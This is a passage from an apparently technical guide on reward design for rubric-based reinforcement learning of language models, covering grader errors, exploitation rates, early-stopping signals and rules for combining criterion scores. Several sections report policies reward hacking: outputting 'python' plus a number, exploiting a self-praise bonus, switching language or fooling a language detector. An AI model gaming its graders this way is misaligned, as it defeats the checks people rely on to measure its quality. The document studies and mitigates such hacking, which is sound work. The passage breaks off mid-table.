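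The sample should include responses from several stages of training, because the policy's writing changes. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) drew 664 criteria from responses written across training and found that its grader, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of them. A pooled figure like this can hide a decline in agreement late in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, therefore recommends reporting both error rates at the start and end of training.

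### Why false positives do more damage

A false negative withholds reward from a good response, but the policy can often find another good response that the grader accepts. A false positive rewards a bad response, and training makes responses like it more common.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two small models learning to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the experimenters could add errors to the checker and still measure true accuracy. In one test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the program that detected the language. Both then kept improving, but later than they would have with a perfect checker.

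False positives had worse effects. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and true accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that it fell from 85.6% to 0.6% for one model. Accepting any response that contained "Certainly" did less harm, because the model could put that word before a proper calculation, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once almost every response earns full credit, the responses in a GRPO group have equal scores and their advantages are zero, so the policy gets no learning signal.

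The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues restricted the errors to one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at first but the results were worse, apparently because the reward pushed every answer in the same direction.

Policies can exploit rubric-based graders in a similar way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus for a known feature, such as self-praise, to a grader's scores. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to do so earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones.

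Errors that follow no pattern are less dangerous, since the policy can't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy. In one experiment on writing code, random false positives did more harm than random false negatives. The trained model scored 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, although the sum of the two error rates, a standard measure of severity, was the same in both cases with errors. False negatives can also do lasting harm if the grader rejects every good answer to one kind of question. Between graders of similar accuracy, the one with fewer false positives is usually safer, but a designer should also read its false positives for anything a policy could repeat.

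### Training against a weak and a strong grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tracks how a grader's errors affect a model over whole training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B graded another, with all other settings identical.

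To choose these two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders' verdicts with the majority vote of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, the policy generated the responses to be judged, using 1,000 prompts in each domain. All figures below are percentages of verdicts.

| Grader | Agreed: medicine | Agreed: science | False positives: medicine | False positives: science | False negatives: medicine | False negatives: science |
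|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Agreement and the two kinds of error add up to about 100% in each domain, so these figures are shares of all verdicts, not error rates like those from *ShellBench*. Suppose the panel rejected 700 of 1,000 criteria and a grader gave 103 false credits. The share in the table would be 10.3%, but the false-positive rate would be 103 out of 700, or 14.7%. Agreement alone is also a poor guide, because in medicine GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B but gave about 50% more false credits.

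During training, the panel regraded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the credit that the policy had just gained was undeserved. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader passes it at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

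Suppose that at one checkpoint the grader credits a reply to the fever message only for its advice on feeding. At the next checkpoint, it also credits urgent care, age and warning signs, but the reply names two warning signs instead of three, and all three panel models reject the warning-signs criterion. If the criteria have equal weights, the exploitation rate is one in three. If the warning-signs criterion has double weight, the rate is two in four. The calculation leaves out feeding because it already had credit. The measure is conservative, because the rate would have been zero if even one panel model had accepted the two signs.

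Under GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, since some criteria will gain false credit between checkpoints by chance. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Increasing the policy's size from 7 billion parameters to 14 or 32 billion didn't avoid the problem, as the medical rate under GPT-4o-mini again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

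The weak grader's scores kept rising in both domains while the reward calculated from the panel's unanimous verdicts levelled off, so the weak grader's scores didn't reveal the plateau. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36.

HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, provided a separate check. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. Training with the weak grader therefore improved the policy at first, and the damage came from continuing that training.

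### Where the false credits came from

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same. Changing the grader can reduce these errors, and the similar mix suggests that changing the criteria might help too.

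Compound criteria accounted for 36%. Usually the response met only one of two joined conditions, and occasionally it gave fewer items than a list required. The bicarbonate criterion in the previous section has this weakness. Splitting it into four criteria, one for each value and each with a quarter of the original weight, removes the ambiguity without increasing the calculation's total weight.

In another 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response never said. For example, a reply to the fever message might say that young babies are vulnerable and that the parent should keep a close watch. A grader could infer that the baby needs immediate medical attention and pass the urgent-care criterion, although the reply never tells the parent to seek care. This type also includes responses that make a recommendation but omit a reason the criterion requires. Asking the grader to quote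 the sentence that meets the criterion, and to fail the response if there isn't one, would make such inferences harder.

The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, mostly responses that were on topic but didn't make the required point. For example, "Give the baby plenty of water" is about fluids, but it doesn't meet the criterion, which requires telling parents to keep offering the usual feeds. The criterion could state that advice to give other drinks does not count.

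A general instruction to be strict is not enough. The grading prompt in these experiments already told the grader to fail a response if any part of a criterion was missing, but it made an exception for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item could be enough. Under that prompt, a reply that names only one of the two signs could meet the criterion "names warning signs, including seizures and blue lips".

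None of these rewordings has been tested directly, and stricter wording can produce new errors. Shan and Shao point out that the wording and layout of criteria can change a grader's scores. Peng and colleagues found that graders sometimes add requirements that a criterion doesn't contain. On coding sessions, their strict prompt raised the balanced accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger grader, by 9.2. Both error rates need to be measured again whenever the wording changes.

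### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how close the policy's responses without a rubric are to those it would write if given one.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and draw ten responses to each test prompt.
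2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same response.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and take the mean over all responses.

If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. Each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it, because e^(−0.3) is 0.74. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. Its negative estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's responses with and without the rubric.

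In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak grader, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, while the grader's own scores were still rising. In the medical runs with that grader, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of the highest panel reward at any of the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training grader's score was highest. The gap located the peak well, but training past the peak would also have lost little panel reward.

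The check would be meaningless if the responses written with the rubric in view had become worse during training. They didn't; in the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Before training, the policy already scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score it reached in training without it.

The method requires access to token probabilities, and any faults in the rubric carry over to its results. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until training ended. But when the same three panel models judged without the rubric, they rated the policy's responses after training as worse than its responses before training.

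### Grading with and without the rubric

The comparison introduced in the previous section used the final policy from the strong medical run. The panel's majority vote produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it. Without the rubric, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each preferred the untrained policy on 68% to 73% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues showed every pair of responses in both orders to cancel any preference for the first response.

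A strong grader reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, on a seven-point scale scored without the rubric. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. But even the science policy trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

The same models made both judgements, so the disagreement must come from what they were asked to look for rather than from a difference in capability. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including content. The instructions for grading without rubrics listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to score, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the untrained policy's shorter responses, and different instructions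 might have produced a smaller difference.

The results also do not show that doctors or patients would prefer the untrained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying passes and failures. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, roughly the level at which human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. The stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80 in both domains, while the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The expert verdicts therefore support the ranking of the two graders, though the stronger one was about as close to the experts as the panel was. These verdicts concerned single criteria in responses written by GPT-4 models. No experts checked the trained policy's responses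 or the panel's overall preferences.

Three models may also share mistakes, so their unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading graders were so correlated that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of models closely related to those on this panel overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. These figures seem low, but they may be well above chance. If overlap means the number of errors two graders share divided by the number that either makes, two independent graders that are each wrong 8% of the time would overlap by only about 4%, so 16% would be four times what chance predicts.

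The safest reading is that accurate grading cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out, though the size of the resulting harm is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. A designer can do the missing check on a small scale by asking experts to compare responses from before and after training without showing them the rubric. If they prefer the earlier responses, a more accurate grader is unlikely to fix the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubric during training. A rival explanation is that the harm comes from the rule that combines the criterion scores.

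## Combining criterion scores into one reward

Most rubric-based training turns the grader's verdicts into a reward with a normalised weighted sum:

R(x, y) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

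*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives fault criteria negative weights, leaves them out of the denominator and raises any total below 0 to 0. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each fault a response avoids. Both versions rank responses in the same order, except that the first gives 0 to every response whose faults outweigh its merits, so those responses all count as equal in training.

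### How easy criteria make up for a vital one

Suppose the five criteria for answering "My baby has a fever" have weights of 3 for urgent care, 1 for age, and 2 each for warning signs, fluids and medicine. Answer A covers urgent care, age and warning signs. Answer B covers everything except urgent care. A scores 6/10 and B scores 7/10, so training favours B, even though B doesn't tell the parent of a six-week-old that the fever alone is a reason to get help at once.

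The policy's existing abilities can make this worse. Its expected reward is found by multiplying each criterion's share of the weight by the probability of meeting it, then adding the results. Raising the probability of giving the fluids advice from 20% to 90% adds 0.14, while raising the probability of giving the urgent-care advice from 20% to 50% adds only 0.09. If the policy can make both changes equally easily, it gains more from the fluids advice despite its lower weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this is typical of medical rubrics, because a correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while a reminder about hydration takes little training beyond pretraining.

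An urgent-care weight above 7 prevents the reversal. The other four criteria weigh 7 in total, so every answer that meets the urgent-care criterion then scores higher than every answer that doesn't. With a weight of 8, A scores 0.73 and B 0.47. This guarantee is lost if someone later adds a few minor criteria without raising the urgent-care weight.

### All-or-nothing groups and vetoes

Another option is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them. If urgent care, age and warning signs form one group with a weight of 6, and fluids and medicine form another with a weight of 4, A still scores 0.6. B fails the first group, so its score falls to 0.4.

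A stricter method is to give mandatory criteria a veto. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing banking tasks, multiplies the weighted sum by 1 if the response meets every mandatory criterion and by 0 otherwise. If urgent care is mandatory, A still scores 0.6 and B scores 0.

The difference between the two rules is clearer with a third answer, C, which gives the urgent-care advice and the warning signs but doesn't ask the baby's age.

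| Answer | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Two groups | Veto on urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent care, age, warning signs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | Age, warning signs, fluids, medicine | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | Urgent care, warning signs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Grouping puts C below B, although C contains the vital advice and B doesn't. The age question is useful, but a reply can be safe without it, so it doesn't belong in a group with urgent care. A group should contain only criteria that are of little use without one another.

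Groups can also offset one another, because the reward still adds them up. If a designer adds two criteria to the second group, each with a weight of 2, an answer like B that meets both scores 8/14, or 0.57, while A drops to 0.43. The original problem then recurs at the level of groups.

All-or-nothing rules can also leave a policy without a training signal and magnify the effect of grader errors. If 5% of a policy's responses meet a mandatory criterion, all eight samples for a prompt will fail it about 66% of the time, and under GRPO their equal scores provide no training signal. If a grader has the 8% false-negative rate measured for *ShellBench* and its errors are independent, a response that meets all three criteria in a group would get the credit only 78% of the time.

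These drawbacks are easier to accept when a near miss is worthless and a program can check the output. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes one in which an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. The instructions earn credit for how closely the simulated part matches the reference only if they first pass a collision check.

### Changing only the combining rule

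*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, tested whether compensation between criteria damages a policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical prompts with GRPO for 300 steps, repeating each run with three random seeds. Most runs had no KL penalty. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed rubric, which resembles the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

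Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. The policy's reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

The study's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model before training begins to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group whatever else the response contains. The grader gives one verdict per group, and the group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. With this reward, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. The reply to the fever message was 5,277 characters long and met both criteria.

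Appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. One of the published rubrics, for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, suggests why. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. The group on recognising an emergency has a weight of 59, so an answer can fail it completely and still score 0.75. An answer also fails this group if it doesn't mention restrictions on eating and drinking, even if it sends the person straight to hospital.

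The experimenters also tried other changes to see which of them moved appropriateness.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
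| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 |

Length alone doesn't explain the collapse. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only about a point. A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed most of the gain in coverage. The experimenters conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. That seems too harsh for ProRubric with a weaker penalty, which kept almost half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness.

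The new weights tripled the importance of critical criteria and removed credit for formatting and duplicates. This had no benefit, but it was a mild test. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of all criteria, so if all the criteria began with similar weights, the critical ones ended with only about 40% of the total weight, and the others could still outweigh them. A much larger weight on one vital criterion, as in the fever example, remains untested.

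The control for the grader is also incomplete, because nobody repeated the training with a stronger grader. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, ranked the policies in nearly the same order as the main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, a model from the training grader's family passed it about 45% of the time if the answer came from the trained policy, and 27.5% of the time if it came from the untrained model. The policy may therefore have been exploiting the grader as well as the way the criterion scores were summed. The scores also come from models, and no clinician assessed the trained policies, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where the maximum is 1).

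### Editing answers to find out what earns reward

The same study includes a test that designers can run before training. The experimenters took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them to mimic what trained policies do, and scored them again. The figures below are average changes in reward, multiplied by 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
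|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row shows how much scores move when nothing of substance has changed, so differences of about a point mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could omit its most important advice and lose almost no points, then gain eight times as many as it lost by mentioning one more item. Grouping removed the reward for a bare mention. ProRubric's failure clauses also penalized the unnecessary test.

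Neither form of grouping greatly reduced the reward when the key advice was deleted, probably because the untrained model's answers already failed many of the groups and had no credit there to lose. It is better to test this deletion on answers that meet the criterion. In the fever example, deleting the urgent-care sentence from an answer that meets all five criteria lowers the reward by 0.3 under the sum, 0.6 under the groups and the full 1.0 under the veto.

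The test needs only a grader and a few hundred answers, not a training run. It shows which changes raise the reward, but not whether the policy will learn to make them.

### Bad addition or missing criteria?

Training on the weighted sum lowered scores on four general criteria, including relevance to the question and freedom from repetition, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Two graders comparing answers without a rubric strongly preferred the trained writing policy. They also preferred the trained dialogue policy, despite its lower score, but disagreed with each other about science.

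Rewarding answers for merely naming an item explains part of this pattern. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much as adding substantial new material, while in writing and science it earned no detectable reward. A science criterion might require a particular derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning the right term. But science answers still deteriorated, because the policy could earn reward by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. Writing rubrics also rewarded added material, and the experimenters don't know why writing improved anyway. The rubrics also differed in length, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and about 30 in the other domains, so the subject may not explain the different results.

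Mahmoud and colleagues attribute a similar reversal to rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal it reports to summing the criterion scores. Its best evidence is the run that regrouped the criteria without rewording them, which recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost when the scores were summed, so the combining rule matters.

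The study also contains good evidence for the other explanation. When the experimenters kept the weighted sum but added a criterion that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. This gain of 8.2 points was close to the 10.8 points from regrouping with ProRubric. Using both brought the score to 43.1, a gain of 17.1 points. The separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain, which suggests that the two remedies mostly correct different faults. However, the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so this test may overstate its benefit.

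The result for a single overall score fits both explanations. Asking the grader for one mark avoids adding up criterion scores, but it also lets the grader consider faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Even ProRubric's failure clauses are partly new criteria, and removing them led to a 2.3-point drop. A designer who sees this kind of collapse will therefore probably need to change both the rubric and the combining rule.

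Other remedies keep the criteria but alter how they count:

- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns reward every time. All responses to a prompt must face the same selection, or their scores aren't comparable. With half the criteria dropped, a stronger grader's average score late in training was 57.4 instead of 50.4 on science questions and 30.1 instead of 28.2 on medical ones. Both policies still got worse after their peak.
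- Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trains on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench from 0.690 to 0.716. Lan attributes the gain to the greater spread of scores within each class (a variance of 0.16 to 0.20, against 0.10 for the weighted sum), but GRPO rescales the spread in any case, so a larger variance alone shouldn't help much.
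- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links criteria in a graph, so that credit for one can depend on another. A reply to the fever message could earn credit for listing warning signs only if it also told the parent what to do when they appear. Someone has to specify these links first.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

So far the scores have been exact zeros and ones. In practice, a grader is more decisive about some criteria than others, which changes how much each one counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by this gain. With equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with a gain of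 0.3.

A criterion with a lower weight can have more influence on the reward than one with a higher weight if its gain is larger. For example, if urgent care has a weight of 3 and a gain of 0.3, its influence is 0.9, while fluids, with a weight of 2 and a gain of 0.9, has an influence of 1.8. For a grader that gives only yes/no verdicts, the gain is the share of met criteria that it passes minus its false-positive rate. Using the *ShellBench* figures, the overall gain is 0.92 − 0.16 = 0.76. Designers can calculate the gain for each criterion from a labelled sample.

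Rescaling every criterion so that the gains are equal can make the combined reward less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this with a small grader, Mistral-7B, using true labels to calculate the gains, the share of response sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened because rescaling gives a criterion that the grader judges poorly as much influence as one that it judges well, and magnifies the random errors in its scores. Suppose that two criteria have gains of 0.9 and 0.3, and that scores on both vary at random by about 0.2. Dividing by the gains increases this variation to about 0.22 for the first criterion and 0.67 for the second.

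Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

R(*a*) − R(*b*) = B + G + E.

B is what the difference would be if all gains were average, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is noise. When *a* meets more criteria than *b*, B favours *a*, but G can favour *b* if the criteria that only *b* meets have the larger gains. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G helped and 86.4% when it hurt. Equalising the gains removes G but increases E.

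Their alternative is to limit extreme scores. The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the grader's probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For each prompt, the method takes four steps:

1. Collect the scores of all responses on all criteria and sort them.
2. Split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median.
3. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one.
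4. Take the weighted average as before.

For example, the scores −12, −10, −9, 8, 10 and 25 split into a low group with a median of −10 and a high group with a median of 10. Clipping the scores to the range from −10 to 10 gives −10, −10, −9, 8, 10 and 10, so the score of 25 can no longer determine the ranking by itself.

With Mistral-7B as the grader, clipping raised the share of correctly ranked sets from 75.3% to 77.2%. Switching to a stronger grader, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more on this dataset, raising the share to 84.9% without clipping. Clipping had a larger effect on training. Averaged over three runs, a model trained on clipped scores reached 52.2 on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, compared with 45.8 for unclipped scores and 43.3 before training. Clipping requires the grader's probabilities, because yes/no verdicts have no extremes to clip.

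In these tests, the correct ranking is based on how many criteria each response meets. By that standard, answer B in the fever example should rank above answer A, because it meets four criteria and A meets three. The results therefore show how to add up imperfect scores faithfully, but not whether adding them up is right. They also provide little evidence about importance weights. Fan and colleagues found that the weights supplied with one dataset lowered accuracy in four of ten comparisons, but the correct ranking counts every criterion equally, so it can't be used to judge whether some criteria deserve more weight.

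### Several rewards in one GRPO group

A reward often adds scores from different sources, such as a rubric, a program check and a length limit. GRPO then normalises only the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences between the rewards.

Suppose two responses are each scored on two yes/no rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the earlier GRPO examples.) The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards, so training treats a success on both like a success on one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves a related point: responses with the same total always get the same advantage, however they earned it. For example, a reply to the fever message that covers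 only urgent care and age scores 0.4, as does one that covers only fluids and medicine.

Differences in scale cause another problem. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, points out that a reward with a large spread can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalises the rewards separately before adding them. For each reward, it subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by the weight. After the rewards are added, a final normalisation across the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Before that last step, the response that earns one reward has an advantage of 0.71 and the one that earns both has 1.41.

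GDPO usually worked better than GRPO in Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, rewarding correct calls on a scale from −3 to 3 and correct formatting with 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 0% correct formatting in this task.

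Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on science questions, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's on one model, 0.1 higher on another and 0.7 lower on a third. *What Broke & Why* records four attempts to use GDPO or variants of it, none of which beat a simpler reward that made other scores depend on correctness. It attributes this to normalising five rewards separately, which diluted the signal from correctness. Two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against GDPO.

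If one of eight responses meets the urgent-care criterion, normalising each criterion separately (with the standard deviation used in the earlier examples) gives that response an advantage of 2.65 for the criterion. If four of eight meet the fluids criterion, each of those four gets 1. This helps when the rare success is the important one. But if seven of eight responses include a heading, the one without it gets −2.65. The influence of each reward now depends on how often responses earn it, which changes during training. Liang and colleagues therefore describe GDPO as another form of implicit weighting. *RAGEN-2* (2026) also shows that dividing by a small spread amplifies noise, a problem Fan and colleagues also met when they equalised gains.

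GDPO doesn't restore every lost difference either. If each response in a group earns exactly one of two equally weighted yes/no rewards, the advantages for the two rewards are opposites and cancel out. Liu, Dong and colleagues nevertheless give such a group as an example of the method's benefit. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a later method, adjusts for correlations between rewards. It can be added to GDPO, but in some cases it only rescales the whole update.

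Normalising rewards does not make the policy prioritise the most important one, and small changes in weight may not either. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn, so the policy met it first and accuracy fell. Halving the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a set of competition problems by less than two percentage points.

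Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on those problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but was still well below the 85.6% before training. The same rule suits the fever message. If replies earn credit for fluids and medicine only when they include the urgent-care advice, A scores 0.6, C 0.5 and B 0.3. This order is sensible, and B still gets some credit for its age question and warning signs.

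### Choosing a rule

A weighted sum suits criteria that can substitute for one another, as in a literature review that becomes more useful with each relevant method it covers. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards this kind of breadth, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. How much each criterion should weigh is a value judgement, but checking the gains at least ensures that the weights have roughly the intended effect.

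Groups suit steps that fail together. In the bicarbonate question, a dose calculated from three correct values and one wrong one is still wrong. Designers can have the grader judge each value separately, then give credit for the group only if all four are correct. ProRubric instead uses one verdict for the whole group, which is effectively a compound criterion, the type that caused the most false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

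A veto should cover only failures that nothing else in the response can make up for, such as a dangerous dose. Before using one, a designer should check how often the policy's current responses pass and how often the grader wrongly fails a good one. If almost every response fails, a conditional reward or a large weight is a better starting point. Multiplying rewards has the same weakness as a veto. When Liang and colleagues multiplied the scores for correctness and formatting, one model produced correctly formatted answers to difficult science questions only 38% of the time, about the same as before training. When they added the scores instead, the rate was 77%.

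A grader's overall verdict is worth trying when quality depends on how the parts fit together or when the important faults are hard to list. It matched ProRubric in medicine and came close in dialogue, without requiring designers to group the criteria. In science it recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. It also leaves no record of which criteria a response met. A designer who chooses it should therefore keep scoring the criteria separately on a sample of responses, even if those scores no longer enter the reward.

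## Setting the balance between competing objectives

Some objectives conflict no matter how well the reward measures them. Exact information about overdoses helps a worried parent, but it also helps a poisoner who asks the same question. If the model can't tell the two apart, it has to give up some usefulness or some safety. The best it can do is reach the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Designers can choose a point on the front before training, let training search for one, or produce several models and choose afterwards.

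### Fixed weights

The simplest method gives each objective a fixed weight. With two objectives, training maximises

w · E[r₁(x, y)] + (1 − w) · E[r₂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The weight w determines how large a loss in r₂ a gain in r₁ can offset. At w = 0.75, a gain of 1 in r₁ offsets a loss of up to 3 in r₂. The trained model's behavior is much harder to predict from w.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a frank one that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a guarded one that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.1. The exponential formula from the first section gives the following results.

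| Weight on helpfulness | Probability of the frank response after training |
|---|---|
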